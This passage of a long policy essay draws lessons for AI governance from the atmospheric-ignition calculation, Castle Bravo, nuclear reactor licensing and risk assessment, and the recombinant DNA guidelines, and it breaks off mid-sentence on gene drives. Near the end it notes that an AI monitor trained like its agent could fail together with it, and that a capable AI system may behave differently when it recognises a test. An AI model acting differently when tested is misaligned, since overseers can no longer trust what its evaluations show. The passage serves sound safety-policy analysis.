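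Resilience works when harm comes as many separate incidents, because people can see the early ones and prepare for the rest. It does little against a failure that leaves nobody able to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a failure speculative, so their case against stricter rules depends largely on their forecast that AI will spread slowly and stay under control. If either part of that forecast is wrong, society may have too little time to adapt. Society can also build resilience while demanding proof of safety before the few releases that could cause irreversible harm, as long as that demand does not prevent people from preparing.

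### Proof when a test would come too late

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to decide whether a test was safe without being able to run a small one first. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller pointed out that a bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth, which might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough heat to fuse the surrounding air too, the reaction could spread across the planet.

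*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Robert Oppenheimer took the idea that a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Further calculations persuaded Teller and the others that the fire could not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. Because the work was secret, no outside scientist checked the calculations, and the people doing them wanted the bomb to work.

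The best-known version of the argument is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar. A fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which radiate X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the fire dies out.

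Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that nuclei colliding with enough energy would always fuse. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, falling to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. That would take the energy from completely fissioning over a million kilograms of fuel, whereas the bomb in the 1945 test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

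The physicists still ended the report by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction in the 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. The report's conclusion was right, but people set off several bombs before anyone checked its main assumption in a laboratory.

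### The Castle Bravo error

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* records that its scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons.

Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would take part in the reaction, but assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would do almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced more material for fusion. Ord writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The designers had left out an important reaction, even if their arithmetic was perfect.

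Radioactive fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over 7,000 square miles. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), it gravely sickened people in the Marshall Islands, where the authorities evacuated 236 islanders. Some of the islands were uninhabitable for years. The fallout also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, one of whom died that September.

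Ord argues that the Castle Bravo error casts doubt on the earlier calculation, because the Castle Bravo scientists had spent much longer on theirs and knew more about fusion. Before a test that might destroy the world, people should demand less than a 1 percent chance of a major mistake.

The comparison is fair but has limits. The Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so a missing reaction could easily make the true yield higher than predicted. In LA-602 the physicists were looking for an upper limit and overstated the danger at each uncertain step, which leaves room for some mistakes. The margin was very large at the temperatures a real bomb could produce. At the extreme temperature where it was only 1.6, an error as large as Castle Bravo's, a factor of more than two, would have eliminated it.

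Ord suggests two checks that would have been possible even in wartime. One group could have had the job of making the best case against the test, including the argument that even a small remaining risk was too much. A separate team could have worked on the problem without seeing the original team's reasoning.

### How small a risk is small enough

In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no such probability and no way to calculate one. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe thought that Compton had made it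 up and that it was far too high.

The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations. Kent found the same kind of confusion more than fifty years later in the debate over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator near New York. Critics feared it might create an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life and described this as a safe limit. Kent worked out that a risk within that limit could still mean up to 120 expected deaths.

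The real risk may have been far below the upper limit, or zero. But Kent argued that if officials wanted to rely on the limit alone, they should compare it with the standards they apply elsewhere. To match the rules on public exposure to radiation, the chance of global catastrophe would have to be no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even ignoring future generations. He recommended that people agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it take part in the debate. Otherwise, scientists can calculate the risk first and then decide that whatever they found is acceptable. Nuclear regulators set numerical safety targets for reactors in advance.

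### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes like the one at Castle Bravo. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

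The first product is the report's figure times the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed times the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose both of those chances are 1 in 1,000. The first product is still almost exactly one in a billion, but the second is one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

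The table starts from a report that gives a risk of one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Scientific mistakes are common enough that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Long arguments also give more chances for error. One safety analysis for the collider near New York had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one. The collider had been running for five years when Max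 Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. Part of it relied on the Earth having survived so far, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and still found the risk tiny.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) leaves it out. The paper suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, was wrong, and treats this as most of the upper limit on the risk. The risk would reach that limit only if disaster were certain whenever the assessment was wrong. The 1 in 10 figure comes from a study of statistical results in two leading journals, where most of the errors were slips in rounding and copying. Few such slips would change a conclusion about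 whether a machine is safe.

The formula also applies to Compton's limit of three in a million. If the ignition argument had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the total risk would have been below that limit only if the chance of igniting the air, given such a flaw, was less than 3 in 10,000. That may well have been true, since most flaws would not have overturned such a large margin, but it needed its own argument.

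Ord and colleagues acknowledge that extra uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. They also argue that their method does not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but there is no known way for it to do so, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that their own argument was wrong, the report's estimate would still rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

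A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose another team makes its own argument that the disaster will not happen, also with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also affect the second, the risk falls only to about one in 10 million. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments in this way. They gave reasons to expect any black holes to evaporate, then showed from the age of certain stars that even stable ones would not destroy the Earth.

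People start with much higher estimates of the risk from an advanced AI system. Suppose an outsider thinks a system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer argues that the chance is one in a million. If the outsider thinks the argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being worthless, which would leave the risk at 10 percent, their overall estimate is about 1 percent. Lowering that estimate to 1 in 10,000 would take an argument with only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worthless. Someone who started with an estimate of one in a million would need hardly any argument at all. Tests of the model can help persuade the outsider, but if the developer designed and ran all of them, the tests may share the same blind spots.

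## Licensing in steps: the practice in nuclear power

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor also has to convince outsiders that the reactor is safe, using an argument that may contain mistakes. In the United States, those outsiders are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency. The NRC gives permission in stages and requires equipment that would limit the damage if the argument turned out to be wrong.

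### From the site to the shutdown order

Under the traditional procedure, a company first applies for a construction permit. It describes the site, including its earthquake and flood risks and the number of people living nearby, and submits a preliminary design with an analysis of the accidents the plant should withstand. NRC staff check the analysis, a committee of outside experts (the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards) gives its own opinion, and the agency holds a hearing. A company that has not yet chosen a reactor can ask for an early site permit first.

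Besides the construction permit, the company needs an operating licence before it can load fuel. This licence depends on the final design, the quality of construction, operator training and emergency plans. After fuel is loaded, operators raise the power in steps, with tests at each level. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for the permit and licence together, but they must still pass an agreed list of inspections and tests before loading fuel.

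The last check comes just before the reactor first starts up, a step that cannot be undone. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, but once the chain reaction starts, the fuel becomes dangerous for many thousands of years and the reactor itself becomes radioactive. The owners of the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, tested it at up to 5 percent of full power in the 1980s, while local officials were refusing to take part in an evacuation plan. The plant cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service. Because of those brief tests, workers had to decontaminate it before they could take it apart.

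An operating licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. NRC inspectors work full time at every plant. The licence sets limits, such as how many emergency pumps must be working. If a plant falls outside a limit and the operators cannot correct this in the time allowed, they must shut the reactor down without waiting for an order. The NRC can also order a shutdown, as it did in 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years. Milder penalties are more common. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) counts 71 escalated enforcement actions by the NRC in 2025, compared with 73 the year before.

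A reactor is still dangerous after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 200 just after the chain reaction stops, and about 15 a day later. Without cooling, that is enough to melt the fuel. Most of a plant's safety equipment is there to remove this heat.

### Layers and margins

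The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, describes nuclear safety as five levels of defence, each there in case the levels before it fail.

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design and careful construction |
| 2 | Catch faults before they become accidents | Automatic controls and regular inspection |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling pumps |
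| 4 | Limit accidents worse than those | Portable pumps, and vents that relieve pressure in the containment building |
| 5 | Protect people if radioactive material escapes | Evacuation |

The levels help only if one fault cannot disable several of them. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor because the cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. Operators managed to keep the fuel cool with other pumps, and the NRC later made companies protect such cables so that one fire would not damage them all.

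Safety margins allow for errors in the calculations. In the worst pipe break that designers have to consider, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because at higher temperatures the metal reacts with steam fast enough to heat itself further. The traditional method also requires engineers to assume that the fuel gives off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. The physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air similarly allowed for error.

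### A number agreed in advance

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for nuclear plants. The average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The plant should also add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk that people in the area die of cancer from other causes. Americans then had a yearly chance of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident and about 2 in 1,000 of dying of cancer, so the goals allowed added risks of about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year.

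An engineer cannot measure either risk directly, so NRC staff worked back to something they could calculate, the core-damage frequency. This is how often a reactor's fuel should overheat badly, per year of operation. They estimated that if a core melted and the containment was wide open, someone living nearby would have about a 4 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer as a result. With one damaged core in every 10,000 reactor-years, the yearly risk is

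10⁻⁴ × 4 × 10⁻³ = 4 × 10⁻⁷,

or 4 in 10 million, a fifth of the limit. The NRC uses 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark when it judges rules and changes to plants, though it is not a condition of any licence.

A goal that limits the risk to each neighbour still permits accidents. The world has about 440 reactors, so if all of them just met the benchmark, a core would melt about once every 23 years. The actual rate has been higher. Five cores melted in the three best-known accidents, over roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years.

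### Multiplying a chain of failures

Engineers estimate core-damage frequency with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, follow each through the systems that should stop it, and multiply the chances that those systems fail. Here is one chain of events, with invented but plausible numbers.

1. The plant loses its connection to the electricity grid, which happens once in 20 years (0.05 a year).
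2. The first emergency diesel generator fails (0.05).
3. The second one fails as well (0.05).
4. Crews do not restore power before the batteries run out and the fuel overheats (0.1).

The product is 0.0000125 a year, or one core melt every 80,000 years. An assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of such chains. The calculation can show which repair would help most even when nobody trusts the total.

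The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If they don't, the result will be wrong even if every number in the calculation is correct. If a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the risk nearly triples. If a tsunami that comes once in 1,000 years cuts the grid connection, floods both generators and keeps repair crews away, the risk from that event alone is 1 in 1,000 a year, 80 times the original figure.

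The first full assessment of this kind, published for the NRC in 1975, drew criticism for understating its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. But the study had also found that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. In March 1979, a small leak and human error led to the accident at Three Mile Island, which melted part of the reactor core.

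### What three accidents changed

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and its core did not melt, but nobody effectively passed on the lesson before the accident at Three Mile Island.

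Afterwards the NRC required better training on simulators, clearer instruments and emergency procedures that do not depend on a correct diagnosis. It also required plans to protect people within ten miles of a plant, which let local officials obstruct Shoreham. The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share reports of near misses.

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the shutdown system contributed to the explosion on 26 April 1986. The control rods had graphite ends that briefly sped up the chain reaction as the rods went in. The operators had put the reactor into an unstable state during a test and did not know about this effect, which engineers had noticed at a similar plant in Lithuania in 1983. After the accident, the Soviet authorities changed the rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of this type, and governments agreed to warn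 one another quickly of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. American rules changed little, because American power reactors did not share the design.

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down correctly after the earthquake of 11 March 2011, and their diesel generators started. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high came over defences built for less than 6 metres and flooded the generators. Three cores melted. In 2008 the owner's staff had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not raised the defences. Japan replaced its regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the new regulator applied stricter rules to existing plants. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable equipment that could cool the fuel after a long loss of power.

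In all three cases somebody had seen a warning that others did not act on. The rules improved because most people survived the accidents and could investigate them, which would not be possible after the final failures described earlier.

### Waste that people can still retrieve

Governments cannot unmake nuclear waste, but they can bury it in a way that lets them change their minds. The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes reversibility, the ability to change or undo decisions as a disposal project goes along, from retrievability, the ability to remove the waste once it is in place. A repository could allow retrieval with great effort and still be irreversible in practice if nobody had kept the money, skills or legal power to act.

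French law requires both. A 2006 act says deep disposal must stay reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 act defines reversibility as the ability of later generations to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste another way. The planned repository, Cigéo, would lie about 500 metres down in clay in eastern France. It must open with a pilot phase, the public must be able to take part in regular reviews, and only parliament can authorise final closure. The national waste agency applied for permission to build it in January 2023.

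This caution has drawbacks. An open repository needs staff, ventilation and guards, and a war or an economic collapse could leave it abandoned with the tunnels unsealed. Sealing it early protects distant generations better, provided the site is sound. The Asse salt mine in Germany was not. Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 drums of waste there without planning to take any out, and water later began seeping in. The government now intends to recover the drums, at a cost of billions of euros.

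### What caution cost

The arguments for closing reactors concern rare accidents, but the plants that replace them do harm every day. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, cites a World Health Organization estimate that fine particles in the air kill 7 million people a year. Germany and Japan closed working reactors after Fukushima, and economists have estimated the effects of those closures.

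Germany had 17 reactors, which made about a quarter of its electricity. It closed eight in 2011, one in 2015 and another by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model to predict each power plant's output, using hourly data on electricity production, demand, prices and weather. They ran the model with and without the closures and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

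Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) breaks this down into $8.7 billion for about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, $1.8 billion for carbon dioxide and $1.6 billion for more expensive electricity. The benefit from avoided accidents and waste came to less than $200 million. In the version published in 2022, they lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

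Even the lower figure is hard to justify by the risk of accidents. Spread across ten reactors, €3 billion a year is €300 million per reactor. If a core melts once in 4,000 reactor-years, as the worldwide record suggests, the average accident would have to cost €1.2 trillion for the closures to break even. Japan's government estimates the cost of Fukushima at well under €200 billion.

Supporters of the phase-out dispute what would have happened without it. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) notes that Germany had cut emissions most in electricity, the sector where it removed nuclear plants, and calls the idea that it could have closed coal plants first "revisionist history". The phase-out may also have won support for wind and solar power that Germany would not otherwise have built. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, tries to allow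 for this and says that coal and imports still replaced most of the nuclear power after counting the faster investment in renewables. But that allowance is a judgement about politics that hourly data cannot confirm.

Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that the study was too narrow, because everyone already knew coal was worse than nuclear power and the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. That is a good question about new plants, which are expensive, but in 2011 Germany was deciding about existing plants, which are cheap to run.

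In Japan every reactor was off by May 2012. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, followed the effect on household electricity bills in 21 cities from 2007 to 2014. Before the Fukushima accident, regions had got between 0 and 44 percent of their electricity from nuclear power, so prices rose by different amounts, such as 38 percent around Tokyo and 14 percent in Okinawa. These differences let the economists separate the effect of prices from nationwide changes. A 10 percent price rise cut electricity use by about 3 percent, more in winter than in summer, and freezing weather killed more people where prices were higher. They attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities to higher prices between 2011 and 2014, and more than 4,500 nationwide if the rest of the country responded the same way.

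The study concludes that the higher prices killed more people than the accident. It cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, which together slightly exceed the 1,280. The conclusion therefore depends on the national figure, which is based on the assumption that temperatures and responses to prices are the same across the country as in those cities. The evacuation deaths also came from a protective measure, not from radiation.

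He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimate a larger death toll and attribute it to the government's electricity-saving campaign. After the shutdown, the government asked people to cut their electricity use, by 15 percent in the Tokyo region, and told them to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. By comparing regions with higher and lower targets, they estimated that the campaign caused about 7,710 early deaths a year, mainly from summer heat. They think higher prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use. The two studies disagree about summer, when Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices. If He and Tanaka are right, Japan could have avoided many of the deaths while keeping its reactors off, by telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

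Japan and Germany could both have reversed their precautions, but Japan kept that option open for longer. It restarted its first reactor in August 2015 and has since restarted more than a dozen. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and their owners have begun dismantling them.

### The American rules in 2026

Slow licensing has drawbacks too. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports the complaint behind an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, which is that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 but only two new reactors have started commercial operation since. The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may continue operating. It also requires the agency to replace its standard assumption that any radiation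 dose carries some risk in proportion to its size, and its rule that doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable.

The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. Officials said at a public meeting in March that they were on schedule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The changes have arrived piecemeal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, found that on 1 September White House reviewers still had the draft of a central rule on reactor licensing and oversight, and the public had not yet commented on it.

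Several of the changes are final. Part 53, a new optional licensing route, dates from March. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies, whereas such assessment used to supplement fixed requirements. This suits new designs that the old rules do not fit, but such designs have few operating records, and a chain of failures missing from the assessment would matter more. In October the NRC allowed applicants to reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. FedScoop reports that critics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and that some critics feared the change would weaken independent review. It also reports the NRC's reply that it would still review every application itself.

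The agency is also shortening hearings and narrowing outside advice. A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for contested hearings, and the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says it applies to proceedings announced from 3 December. A second rule, published on 17 November, would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviews the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says this rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC is losing staff as well. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that senior people would "be replaced by interns and fellows".

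Faster decisions need not be worse, since much of the old delay came from paperwork and repeated reviews. But the NRC is cutting review time, outside advice and experienced staff all at once, and it would rely on all three to notice if the faster process was missing something.

### What carries over to AI

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering, and several of its practices could apply to AI. A developer can place the strictest check just before the irreversible step, which for an open model is publishing the weights. It can agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone calculates the actual risk, let inspectors work on its premises, and write down the conditions that require a shutdown. Companies can share near misses, as American nuclear operators began to do after Three Mile Island. They can also build layers of protection, provided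 the layers do not fail together. If the same company trains an AI agent and the AI system that monitors it on similar data, both could fail for the same reason, like two generators in one basement.

Other parts of the practice depend on facts about reactors. A reactor stays in one place, and its owner can keep people out. The developer of an AI model has somewhat similar control while hosting it, but loses that control by publishing it. Engineers also know that a reactor accident happens when the fuel loses its cooling and overheats, so they know what to measure and how much margin to leave. Nobody has found an equivalent of the temperature limit for an AI system. Reactor risk assessment relies on the records of thousands of pumps and valves, which fail at fairly steady rates. Multiplying average failure rates could be badly misleading for an AI system, because attackers look for the combination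 of weaknesses that works, and a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, and one that did would have to work much faster. An 18-month review is short compared with the 60 years a reactor design can stay in use, but developers often replace an AI model within a year.

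## Containing first, widening later: the practice in biotechnology

When biologists learned to move genes between species in the early 1970s, they could not tell which of their experiments, if any, were dangerous. Nuclear regulators could draw on records of broken pumps and of accidents that people had survived, but the biologists had no accidents to learn from. They stopped a few kinds of experiment, did the rest behind strict barriers, and lowered the barriers as evidence came in. This worked well for bacteria that nobody wanted outside a laboratory, but it is harder with organisms that people want to spread or that would be dangerous as soon as they existed.

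### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* explains how researchers cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA with an enzyme, insert a piece from another species and put the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene every time it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in human intestines. It exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a gene for a poison might escape and spread.

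In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group admitted that they were going by "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile work.

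Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories had mastered the technique, no company yet depended on it, and the signatories had asked for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

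### Matching the barrier to the risk

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the meeting had decided most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk and were strictest at the beginning. The meeting also decided that scientists should still not copy genes from highly dangerous germs, copy toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

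The participants also agreed to use bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Weakening the bacteria limits the harm from an escape, which sealed rooms only make less likely. Berg and colleagues warned that researchers must test the weakened strains thoroughly before relying on them.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines that set four levels of physical containment.

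| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary precautions of a hospital laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for steps that throw droplets into the air |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through built-in gloves |

There were also three levels of biological containment, from EK1, the standard laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, to EK3, a weakened strain that had passed the most testing. Researchers could trade physical containment for biological, so for primate DNA they could use either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. Putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli* needed only P1, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

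An EK2 strain had to leave no more than one survivor in 100 million under test conditions. At that rate, spilling a millilitre of dense culture, which holds about a billion bacteria, would leave about ten survivors. Spilling ten litres would leave about 100,000, which shows why the scientists at Asilomar worried about volume. The NIH guidelines also banned deliberate release, as the agency noted in its 1976 draft environmental impact statement.

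The rules bound only institutions that took federal money, though most companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

### How the rules came down

Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, thought the guidelines needed revising within six months. He writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who drafted them should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. But NIH had not set up a procedure for changing the guidelines, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

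NIH also paid for experiments to measure the danger. In one, researchers planned to put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and see whether the bacteria infected mice. An opponent of the research sued to stop the test, but a court refused to block it in March 1978. The researchers found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered many containment levels and exempted the safest experiments. They also let anyone propose a change, which NIH would publish for comment before an open committee meeting. NIH then relaxed the rules quickly. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that NIH lowered the requirements for some work with K-12, the host in about 80 percent of studies, in January 1980, and exempted research with the strain in July 1981. Two scientists proposed making the whole code voluntary, but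 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments in twenty years without any documented harm to public health. By then most of the experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them.

Nobody had evidence of safety in 1974, so the good record since then does not show that the pause was a mistake. It does suggest that the later years of delay were wasted, since experts had agreed about K-12 eighteen months before NIH changed the rules. Caution worked here because researchers could study the feared harm in containment and learn about it while they waited.

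### What Asilomar left out

In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and two colleagues argue that Asilomar is a poor model for later technologies. The organisers kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda, and nobody came from the developing world. Participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks. Jasanoff and her colleagues see the later fights over genetically modified crops as the public reopening questions the scientists had closed. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

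Berg and Singer reply that leaving out ethics was deliberate, because the meeting was short and the applications were too speculative to discuss usefully. That is a reasonable defence of one meeting's agenda, but it does not explain why so few outsiders helped write the rules that followed.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that outsiders could have handled the subject. In 1976 the city council stopped P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months and appointed a board to study it. The board's members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research continue with a few restrictions beyond the national ones.

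The gap on deliberate misuse lasted longer. In June 1982 the NIH committee voted not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was running a large secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A ban in the American guidelines would not have stopped that programme. Sealed laboratories protect the public from accidents, but not from people inside them who mean harm.

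### Gene drives: the inheritance arithmetic

Animals normally pass a given copy of a gene to half of their offspring. A gene drive changes this by carrying the instructions for a molecular cutter. In an animal with one copy of the drive, the cutter cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. If this works in a share c of cases, the animal passes the drive to (1 + c) / 2 of its offspring, which is 95 percent when c is 0.9. If carriers are as healthy as other animals and mate at random, a drive with frequency p in one generation has a frequency in the next of

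p + c × p × (1 − p).

If c is the chance that a gene copies itself onto the matching chromosome, an ordinary gene has a c of zero and its frequency stays the same. A gene drive with a c of 0.9 that starts at a frequency of 1 percent reaches 22 percent after five generations, 58 percent after seven and 99 percent after ten. Ten generations take malaria mosquitoes about a year.

A drive can also spread while harming its carriers. If they leave a share s fewer offspring than other animals, a rare drive grows in each generation by a factor of

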